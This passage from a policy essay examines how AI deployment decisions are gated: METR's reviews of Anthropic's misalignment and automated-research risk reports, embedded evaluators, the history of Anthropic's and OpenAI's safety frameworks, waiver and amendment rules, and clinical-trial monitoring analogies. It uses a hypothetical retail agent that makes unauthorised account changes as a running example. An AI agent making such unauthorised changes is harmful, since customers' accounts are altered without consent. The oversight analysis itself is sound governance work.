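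Outside reviews also arrive late. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with each new model, and sends it to any outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust. It then asks for public comments within 30 days. A model could easily be in use for more than six months before an outside review of it appears. Anthropic publishes its own analysis sooner when it releases a significantly more capable model. It requires a full outside review only when a report covers models past its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

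### METR's reviews

METR, the evaluation organisation, has reviewed several of these reports. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research, and said that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. In its risk report that month, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published the original review and an updated one in May, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report accordingly.

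In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

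The reviewers thought the models were probably safe but that Anthropic had not shown it. If the burden of proof is on the team, that verdict should lead to a hold. But Anthropic was already using the models, and the review was not a condition of continuing.

The terms of the October review were also weak. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto makes a published review less informative, because readers cannot know whether the company suppressed other reviews.

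METR had better terms in November, when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of automated research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it saw extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether it was important to METR's findings. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

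Readers still have to trust METR about evidence they can't see. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's related report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic refused on 4 December because the redacted material could help other developers move faster, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Byrne (2026) asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. This would address Anthropic's stated worry about publication and let someone outside the arrangement check METR's reasoning.

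### Embedded evaluators

Most outside testers have used a model much as a customer would, which reveals little about how the developer monitors its own agents or controls their permissions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 proposal from the research organisation GovAI, recommends giving evaluators access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. They would start with the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents and model alignment.

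Anthropic has adopted part of this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

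These evaluators can report incidents and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, but they have no announced power to stop a release. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that they are not a meaningful check, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but banks have no power to remove their supervisors. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

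Gyges is right that METR has no authority, but the Gujarat auditors had none either. Their honest reports changed what plants did because a regulator could act on them. METR's reports can reach the public, Anthropic's staff and its Trust, but none of these can penalise the company as a regulator could. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, which would at least stop a company from ending the arrangement when it disliked the results.

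Anthropic acknowledges that there is also no settled system for funding independent evaluation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and its other large partner, the consultancy Accenture, each expect to invest at least \$1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in models that customers can use soon.

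Developers could pay into a common pool, with a public body assigning the evaluators, as in Gujarat. Random assignment would be difficult at first because few organisations have the skills, and each additional one that sees a developer's secrets could leak them. But the pool would be useful even without random assignment, since no developer could threaten to take its money to another evaluator.

### Illinois's audits

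From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes this as the first such state requirement. An auditor's objection would not by itself stop a deployment, because an annual audit does not require the auditor's consent before each release. Developers now replace models within months, so auditors will often examine models that customers no longer use. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors' incentives will also resemble those in Gujarat's old system.

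The existing arrangements rarely combine distance from the company with the power to stop anything.

| Reviewer | Who chooses and pays | Would a no stop the expansion? |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's technical authority | NASA, outside the programme's budget | Yes, unless the administrator overrules it |
| Boeing's authorised representatives | Boeing, now with FAA approval of each person | Yes, formally |
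| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI's board committee | OpenAI | Yes, it can delay a release |
| Anthropic's Trust | Existing trustees choose new ones | Only where the case relies heavily on competitors' risks |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses, METR takes no payment | No |

The retailer can make sign-off more independent while keeping it within the company. Its board could appoint the head of the fraud team and set that person's pay, with no bonus tied to the agent. A refusal to sign off would then put deployment on hold. Only the chief executive could lift the hold, with a written rationale and a report to the board, as for a waiver.

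### Dependence on the company's information

Reviewers can only assess what they see, even if they are free to say what they think. Anthropic's internal report contained examples that the public version left out, and these led METR's October reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They would not have known about examples that Anthropic had omitted from both versions.

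A reviewer who can draw raw records is much harder to mislead. Suppose the agent's team has left 2% of logged incidents out of its file. A fraud team that picks 150 incidents at random from the original logs and looks for each one in the file has a

$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 95\%$$

chance of finding at least one omission. This works only if the logs themselves are complete, so someone other than the agent's team should run the logging.

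Publishing evidence also lets people judge the reviewer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that when evaluators give only a high-level verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence and methods as possible. For questions like misalignment, where nobody can simply repeat the measurement, such publication may be the closest available substitute for the repeat visits in Gujarat.

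### The cost of waiting

A second review takes time and stops some safe expansions. In the earlier set of 100 proposed expansions, the floors and a sound judge let through 1.8 unsafe ones. A signatory who is as good as the judge and errs independently would reduce that to 0.54 but would stop about 6.5 more safe expansions.

If each of those wrong holds costs the retailer \$200,000, the total is \$1.3 million. Suppose also that the signatory takes two weeks, starts only after the judge has approved, and each week of delay costs \$20,000 per expansion. Delaying about 65 safe expansions would then cost \$2.6 million. The sign-off is worthwhile if a wrong go costs more than about \$3.1 million.

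If the fraud team instead works during the two-week audit, nobody waits for it, and the sign-off is worthwhile once a wrong go costs more than about \$1 million. Embedded evaluators also avoid the delay, since they already know the system when a decision arrives. A wrong go on a small expansion that the retailer can quickly reverse may cost less than \$1 million, so the fraud team could reasonably check a sample of such decisions afterwards.

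### When the second signature weakens the first

People may check less carefully when they know that someone else will check too. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medicine at an Australian children's hospital, where many drugs needed a check by two nurses. The second nurse nearly always knew the first one's answer beforehand, so independent checks were very rare. They found no clear sign that the required double checks reduced errors. The study observed ordinary practice and did not assign nurses to check alone, so its evidence is weaker than an experiment's would be.

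Suppose the retailer's judge and signatory each relax because of the other, and each approves a share $q$ of the unsafe expansions that reach them. The number that get through is

$$20 \times 0.3 \times q^2.$$

This exceeds the 1.8 that one careful judge would let through when $q$ is above $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 55%. Two people who each approve 60% of unsafe expansions therefore let through more than one person who approves 30%. If only the judge relaxes and the signatory stays careful, the gate does no worse than it would with one careful person.

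The retailer can make the checks more independent by having the fraud team record its decision before it learns the judge's. It can also have each signer vouch for something different, so that neither can assume the other has done the same work. For example, the fraud team might sign a statement that it tried and failed to take over 50 test accounts, while the head of operations signs one that there are enough clerks to handle a rollback.

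## Changing the floors

The retailer's floor of 5 unauthorised changes per 10,000 tasks restrains the head of operations only if they can't rewrite it, so how firm a floor is depends on the rule for amending it.

### Amendments and waivers

A waiver applies to one expansion, while an amendment changes the floor for all future gates. Suppose the limit is 5 unauthorised changes per 10,000 tasks, and a waiver lets the agent run at a rate of 6 for two weeks, handling 12,000 tasks a day. Customers then suffer about 17 more unauthorised changes than they would at the limit. If the retailer instead raises the floor to 6, an agent that runs at the new limit and handles 20,000 tasks a day makes 730 more unauthorised changes a year.

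A good case for a waiver depends on something unusual about one expansion, whereas a good case for an amendment applies equally to agents that haven't been built yet. If a proposal to amend a floor mentions a launch date, the team probably wants a waiver.

If a company makes waivers hard to get and amendments easy, people will propose a lot of amendments. The opposite mistake is to keep a bad floor and waive it every time. If the chief executive has already granted three waivers for the same reason, the retailer should either amend the floor openly or refuse a fourth.

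### An invalid test and a threshold within reach

A week before a launch decision, the retailer's auditors discover that their sampling program skipped every task the agent handled at night. The test result is now invalid, whether the agent passed or failed. The team has to show that the rate is below the limit, so the launch is on hold until the auditors have run a proper test. The team will rightly object that the mistake wasn't its fault, but that doesn't make the agent any safer.

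An error in counting is easier to fix, because the auditors can recount under the same rule. But people may look for errors only after a bad result. Suppose the auditors found nine unauthorised changes, two more than the test allows, but had wrongly counted two harmless changes and wrongly cleared two harmful ones. If they recheck only the nine, the count falls to seven and the agent passes, whereas if they recheck every doubtful task, the count stays at nine. A second auditor who doesn't know the first result should therefore do the recount.

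Deciding what to do is harder when a new model is about to cross a threshold. People often discover that a threshold is badly worded only when a model gets close to it, so a late change isn't proof of bad faith. But this is also when they have the strongest motive to find the wording inadequate.

In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. That may well be right, but OpenAI had sixteen months to work on the rules for Critical models while it had no such model.

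### When a rival ignores the limit

Suppose a competing shop uses an agent that makes 15 unauthorised changes per 10,000 tasks, and its faster service draws customers away. The retailer's managers may want to relax their own floor, but that would put the retailer's customers at greater risk whatever the competitor does. The argument for relaxing a floor is stronger when the harm could fall on anyone, as in a biological attack. If a terrorist can get the same help from another company's model, one company's safeguards prevent less harm.

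The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has a clause for this situation. It applies if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
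- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The third condition prevents two companies from taking turns to undercut each other, since each would have to stay stricter than the other. But it lets a careful company lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one. If a rival's safeguards stop half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could drop to 55% and still meet this condition. The first condition might rule that out, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself. The clause could also apply indefinitely if the rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall them.

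### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has since published eight more. The early versions matched capability levels with sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, includes filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. Under these versions, Anthropic would pause a model's development and deployment if the model was about to reach a new level and the safeguards were not ready. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

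The pause always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it widened in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. From the second version, Anthropic could also loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, which could easily happen in ordinary competition. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate.

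The changelog that Anthropic publishes with the policy records many other changes to the floors.

| Version | Main changes to the floors |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced tests specified in advance with a case that the model is far enough below the threshold. Reaching the threshold for autonomous replication now led to more evaluation, not automatically to stricter safeguards. Added a threshold for AI research |
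| 2.1, March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two. Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests by the time Anthropic had models at the current level |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the pause and redefined the AI research threshold |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold and noted that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
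| 3.2, April 2026 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again |

Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

Not every change loosened the policy, and it can be hard to tell which ones did. In version 3.0, the threshold for new weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The later wording requires a more capable model, able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. But it also covers less destructive weapons, which need only be able to do about as much damage as COVID-19.

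The insider exclusion is easier to classify, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect. It argued that the threats behind the standard didn't require protection from insiders, partly because so few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier.

### Version 3.0 and the AI research threshold

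Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its own commitment to ASL-3 safeguards. Stronger measures, such as security against theft by the most capable states, became recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone. It also began publishing risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments.

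The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Both rules require delay only when Anthropic has this evidence, so neither applies when it is unsure how close its rivals are, which is probably most of the time.

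The AI research threshold is meant to mark when AI dramatically speeds up its own development. In version 3.0, a model met it if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also meet the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" progress at twice the earlier rate, with automation a plausible cause and further acceleration likely.

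In the July revision, Anthropic also settled a difficult case. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace because researchers had used up the easy ideas, but AI tools doubled it, so the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, because the trend might continue without accelerating.

This revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date for which Anthropic's August risk report assessed its models. METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR used figures from the private version of the report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. The revision probably didn't determine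 the outcome, since it concerned a constant or slowing pace and Anthropic's was rising. But because the result was so close to the threshold, a change of wording a week earlier is bound to look suspicious.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. At that threshold, the policy calls for Anthropic to log and analyse all critical AI development, do ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment systematically and improve its tests of safeguards, but it does not require a pause.

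### The dispute over dropping the pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that the threat of a pause distorted Anthropic's assessments. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have meant pausing for years, because no company could soon meet the security standards that threshold implied. Karnofsky (2026), in *responsible scaling policy v3*, describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, but doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

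Suppose, for example, that a company would eventually lose \$10 billion if it hid that it had crossed a threshold. If declaring the crossing means \$100 million of extra safeguards, a company that considers only its own costs will declare once the chance that it has crossed exceeds 1%. If declaring means a pause that costs \$5 billion, the company will wait until the chance exceeds 50%.

Anthropic's other main argument is that pausing alone would not lower the total risk, because less careful developers would take the lead. How far this is true depends on the harm. Suppose each user of Anthropic's models creates a risk $a$, each user of a rival's creates a larger risk $b$, and a share $s$ of Anthropic's users switch to the rival during a pause. The pause raises the total risk if

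$$sb > a, \quad\text{or}\quad s > \frac{a}{b}.$$

If the rival's models are twice as risky, that happens once more than half of the users switch. The calculation doesn't apply in the same way to risks from Anthropic's use of its own models in research, because no customers move elsewhere when Anthropic stops using them there. A rival might still overtake Anthropic, but it could pause some internal work for a few weeks without losing its place.

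Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, it found a "zone of ambiguity", in which it could not show whether a model's risks were low or high. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of high risk more than nine months after activating ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. He expected most people to see a pause based on such evidence as crying wolf.

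Critics reply that Anthropic removed a limit it was close to reaching. Karnofsky's own account supports them on the timing. He reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Anthropic declared the new AI research threshold met less than nine months after dropping the pause. A commitment to pause is only useful if it still applies when pausing would require a large sacrifice. Some critics also say that Anthropic's staff had described the pause as binding and that people had relied on this. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, but points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy.

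The critics are right that Anthropic could have responded differently to the pressure on its assessments. It could have kept the pause and had an outsider decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, instead of leaving that to the people who would bear the consequences of a pause. This would not have addressed the argument about rivals, though, and Anthropic says few organisations could do such reviews.

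The November declaration gives each side some support. Anthropic declared the threshold met on expectation alone, which a company facing a pause would have been much less likely to do. But it did so in a document where misleading investors is illegal, and two days later Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Critics can add that Anthropic has now passed a threshold of the kind that once implied a pause, without having to stop anything.

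Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively to the change but became more positive after studying the details. In their view, Anthropic had three options: keep the pause requirement and obey it, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly. They prefer the third, because using the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused.

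Anthropic amended its policy by dropping the pause. Using the exception would have been more like a waiver, because the pause would have remained the default and Anthropic would have had to explain each departure from it. Karnofsky considered this but decided against it, partly because staff would have had to follow two incompatible plans. Karnofsky also feared that if Anthropic used the exception and nobody reacted, other companies would learn that they could drop such commitments whenever they became inconvenient. That danger is real, but they could learn the same thing from version 3.0. Williams and Freund worry that some companies will weaken their own policies without adding reports like Anthropic's new ones.

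On balance, Anthropic was right to change a commitment that it didn't intend to keep. It made the change openly, so this was not a slide. It had rejected the quieter alternative of defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them. But it could have replaced the pause with something stronger. For example, Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability, which would add little burden.

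### What keeps a self-imposed floor in place

A company tends to keep its own floor as long as meeting it is easier than changing it. ASL-3 was difficult but achievable, and Karnofsky believes that without the policy Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to attempts to bypass their safeguards. The requirement got many busy teams to work on the same problem. At the higher levels, complying came to mean a pause of perhaps years, while changing the policy still meant some criticism and lost trust.

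Floors without outside enforcement can therefore make a company do useful work it might otherwise postpone, but they are unlikely to make it give up its position in a race. Anthropic comes close to saying this in its policy, which recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

California's SB 53, the frontier AI law in force since January 2026, gives a large developer that no longer wants to meet a floor in its published safety framework a reason to amend it publicly instead of quietly ignoring it. The state can fine a large developer up to \$1 million for each failure to follow its own framework. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

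The law does not require anyone to approve the change, and it sets no standard for a good justification. The developer can publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change, so it could release a model under the new floor before outsiders know why the floor changed. The duty to explain may not cover the best-known policies. Anthropic meets its SB 53 obligations through a separate compliance framework, so it probably had no legal duty to explain why it dropped the pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, though it published its reasons the same day.

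### Rules for amending a floor

Four rules would make it harder to change a floor for the sake of one launch. Anthropic's latest policy and OpenAI's April 2025 framework mostly lack them.

| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No change while a gate is open | No | No |
| Changes apply only from the next release | No, a new version can take effect on the day it appears | No |
| Approval from above the people who make go decisions | Yes, the board approves changes after consulting the Trust | No, the leadership decides both, though the board can reverse it |
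| Tightening is quick and loosening is slow | No | No |

The retailer bans changes to its floors while a gate is open, which is from the start of the auditors' test until the decision. If the agent makes eight unauthorised changes during the test, nobody can then lower the required confidence to 90% to let it through. A developer that releases a model every few weeks would always have a gate open, so under a complete ban it could never change its floors. It could instead judge each test by the floor that was in force when the test began.

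**A changed floor takes effect only from the next release.** A team could exploit this rule by withdrawing its agent and resubmitting it the next day as a new release, so the retailer should require a new test after any amendment that loosens a floor. If an assessment is already under way, the company can report the result under both wordings. If Anthropic had done this in its August risk report, readers could have seen whether the July revision made any difference.

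The retailer's chief executive grants waivers, so its board should approve amendments. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy, but the company still published five versions in less than five months of 2026. Board approval helps little if the directors want the same launches as the executives. Requiring the consent of Anthropic's Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, would be a stronger check than consulting it.

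The retailer could tighten a floor the same day but give 90 days' public notice before loosening one. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, so outsiders could object only afterwards. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and wished it had come much sooner, but three months' notice would have been a modest addition to that year. If a bad floor wrongly stops one safe expansion a month, at \$200,000 each, the wait costs about \$600,000. The chief executive can reduce that by waiving the floor for the most urgent one.

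Without some limit, this last rule would make floors stricter over time, because people would tighten them after every scare and rarely bother to loosen them. A sudden tightening should expire after 90 days unless the board confirms it. The "sunrise effect" at Cape Canaveral is a good model for loosening, because officials changed the limit after taking measurements, not during the countdown it had put at risk.

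The retailer also needs a way to tell loosening from tightening. It can apply the proposed wording to its old test results and to some invented results near the limit. If any result changes from a fail to a pass, the amendment counts as loosening, even if it is stricter in other ways. Anthropic's revised weapons threshold would count as loosening, because some models that crossed the old threshold would not cross the new one.

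A company can also amend its amendment rules, so the same four rules should apply to those changes. The company would still control every change. The retailer could give up some of that control by writing its floor into its contract with the bank that handles its payments. The bank loses money when thieves get into customers' accounts, so it would have good reason to refuse a looser floor.

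## How the parts work together

### Six versions of the gate

In the earlier comparison of 100 proposed expansions, a judge under pressure approved 90% of them, safe or not. But pressure to say yes should also make a judge less likely to hold a safe expansion. Suppose instead that the judge approves 90% of the 20 unsafe expansions and 98% of the 80 safe ones. The floors still stop 70% of the unsafe expansions and 10% of the safe ones.

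The chief executive waives the floors for 30% of the expansions they block, but cannot tell which are safe. The fraud team refuses to sign off on half of the unsafe expansions that reach it and 5% of the safe ones. A waiver lifts only the floors, so a waived expansion still needs the judge's approval.

| Gate | Wrong goes | Wrong holds |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement alone | 18 | 1.6 |
| Floors that approve by themselves | 6 | 8 |
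| Floors and judge | 5.4 | 9.4 |
| Floors and judge, with waivers | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| Floors, judge and sign-off, with waivers | 4.6 | 10.7 |
| Floors, judge and sign-off, no waivers | 2.7 | 13 |

With waivers but no sign-off, for example, the number of wrong goes is

$$20 \times (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3) \times 0.9 \approx 9.2.$$

A pressured judge adds little to the floors. It prevents 0.6 wrong goes and causes 1.4 more wrong holds, whereas the fraud team prevents 2.7 wrong goes and causes 3.5 more wrong holds.

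Waivers raise the number of wrong go decisions by 70% because the floors block 14 unsafe expansions and only 8 safe ones, so a chief executive who picks blindly from the blocked cases will mostly approve unsafe ones. A chief executive who looked carefully, and waived the floors for 30% of the safe cases but only 5% of the unsafe ones, would raise the number from 5.4 to just 6.0.

These figures, like the earlier ones, rest on the assumption that everyone's errors are independent. If the fraud team reads only the audit results that the floors already use, the strictest gate may have 5.4 wrong go decisions instead of 2.7.

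The table also leaves out rollback triggers, which reduce the harm from each wrong go decision but not the number of wrong decisions. If a trigger prevents nine tenths of the harm, 9.2 wrong go decisions with it do about as much damage as 0.9 without it. A reliable trigger may therefore be worth more than any other part when the retailer can reverse the expansion.

### Ten gates in a row

A system usually passes several gates on its way to full release. If the chance of a waiver at each gate is 5%, the chance of at least one in ten gates is

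$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

One waiver in ten gates may do little harm if nobody treats it as a precedent. Suppose each gate has a 5% chance of a waiver, so that a system averages 0.5 waivers over ten gates. If the chance rises to 50% at every gate after the first waiver, because each team cites the one before, the average rises to 1.4. Systems that get at least one waiver then average 3.5.

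Repeated submissions also make an unsafe agent more likely to be approved. At a gate with floors and a pressured judge, an unsafe expansion has a 27% chance of approval. If the team submits it five times unchanged, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one approval is 79%. Adding the fraud team lowers this only to 52%. The retailer should therefore reopen a gate only after the team has named what it changed or what new evidence it has.

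### Taking one part away

Suppose the retailer starts with floors, a pressured judge and sign-off, and allows no waivers. Dropping the floors immediately raises the number of wrong go decisions from 2.7 to 9, dropping the sign-off raises it to 5.4, and dropping the judge raises it only to 3. Over time, each missing part can also let standards slip in a different way.

Without floors, judges tend to compare each result with the last one they accepted. If they approved the agent at 5 unauthorised changes per 10,000 tasks, 5.5 looks close enough, and then 6 looks close to 5.5. NASA accepted growing damage to the shuttle's O-rings in much the same way.

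If the retailer drops the judge and lets the floors approve expansions, the floors may not keep up with what the agent does. The retailer wrote them for an agent that changes addresses and passwords. Two years later the agent also negotiates refunds, and no floor covers refunds. The gate now checks a smaller share of the agent's work, even though the thresholds haven't changed. Dropping even a weak judge can therefore do more harm than the immediate figures show.

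When the reasons for an exception aren't written down, people remember the exception but forget the reasons. If Daniel Reyes had explained the postal strike only in a meeting, the team might remember the following spring that 6 complaints per 1,000 tasks had been acceptable but forget the strike.

Without a rollback trigger, a fault that appears after the expansion can come to seem normal. Suppose the agent's rate of unauthorised changes doubles in March and nobody proposes a pause. By June the team may present the higher rate as the agent's usual performance and measure the next version against it.

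Without independent sign-off, the agent's team decides which changes are unauthorised, so it can undercount them. The polluting plants in Gujarat had a similar arrangement when they paid their own auditors.

Without rules for changing the floors, the team can respond to a bad result by asking for a higher threshold. Of the ways the gate can weaken, this is the easiest for an outsider to spot, provided the company keeps old versions of its floors.

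### How clinical trials combine the parts

Medical researchers have used a similar combination for decades. While a large trial is running, a small committee of doctors and statisticians reviews the results so far and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Each review is much like a gate, because continuing usually means giving the treatments to more patients.

The statisticians decide in advance how large a difference between the groups would justify stopping at each review. These stopping boundaries have to be stricter than an ordinary statistical test, because looking at the data repeatedly makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance.

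The US Food and Drug Administration's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends agreeing on a written charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient joins. The charter covers the questions the committee must address, the recommendations it can make and the criteria for stopping early. Members should have no financial ties to the trial's sponsor beyond their pay for this work, and none to its direct competitors. The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026).

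The FDA usually expects less proof to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit. The burdens of proof at a deployment gate differ in a similar way. Stopping a trial for benefit resembles a go decision because it can lead doctors to give the treatment to everyone. But if the treatment also seems to be working, the committee monitoring the trial may need firmer evidence of a side effect before it can weigh that harm against the benefit.

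The committee only recommends, and the sponsor makes the final decision. *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (Grant, Altman and colleagues, 2005), a review for Britain's health service of how these committees work, found that most experts prefer an advisory role because the organisers are ultimately responsible for the trial. Sponsors seem to follow the advice. In one small survey of North American research groups, only one of the 11 that replied knew of a trial in which someone had overruled a committee's decision to stop or change it. A likely reason is that anyone who wants to object has not seen the data.

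Some trials also specify what happens when the organisers reject the advice. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* is the plan for a trial of extra drug treatment around an operation for bowel cancer that has spread within the abdomen. Under its criteria, the trial would end after 80 patients if fewer than half of those assigned the extra treatment had completed the operation, or if their rate of major complications was at least 20% higher. The steering committee makes the final decision but must tell the ethics committee if it departs from the advice. At the retailer, the chief executive's report to the board about each waiver would serve the same purpose.

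Grant and colleagues also mention a suggestion that a panel of five settle disputes. The sponsor and the steering committee would each supply two members and agree on an independent fifth. Anthropic could use a similar panel if its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer disagreed.

### When a committee departs from its boundary

In a British trial of ways to prevent pressure sores, patients lay on either a standard mattress or a gel bed during surgery. At the first review in June 1995, after 181 patients, the difference between the groups had already crossed the stopping boundary. Grant and colleagues report that the committee still recommended continuing, because it thought doctors would need a larger trial to be convinced. It also worried that judging sores was subjective and that rates differed between hospitals.

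At the second review, the result was back inside the boundary. At the third, after 399 patients, it was outside again, and the committee suspended recruitment. The trial ended with 446 patients, compared with the 1,085 a conventional design would have needed. The final results were consistent with those at the third review.

The departure was reasonable, but another 265 patients joined after the first review, and if the trial split them evenly, about 130 had surgery on the surface that turned out to be worse. The same decision would be much harder to defend if the outcome were death. The committee was also less independent than the FDA would like, since one of its three members sat on the committee that funded the trial.

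A British leukaemia trial comparing four courses of treatment with five shows more clearly why committees need this freedom. *Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* (2003) reports that at two reviews in 1998, the fifth course seemed to reduce the odds of death by 53% and then by 45%. If the extra course had no effect, differences that large would arise by chance only about 0.3% and 0.2% of the time. The committee thought the benefits were too large to be medically plausible and didn't recommend stopping. The trial continued and, with 1,078 patients, found no evidence of any benefit.

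A stricter boundary might not have prevented this mistake. The plan for *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke* suggests that a difference of at least three standard errors may be needed to justify stopping early, although it adds that nobody can specify the right criterion precisely. The leukaemia trial's second result was about 3.1 standard errors from zero, so a committee that applied that threshold automatically would have stopped the trial for a benefit that later disappeared.

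*Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* concludes that trials should not use fixed stopping rules based on a predetermined level of significance. This is a good argument against using a fixed threshold to approve a treatment, but a weaker one against using a fixed threshold to stop something harmful. In both trials, the committee used its freedom to ask for more evidence, which judges in a hybrid gate already have. Neither trial supports going ahead after a limit on harm has been crossed.

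### What a gate can borrow from trials

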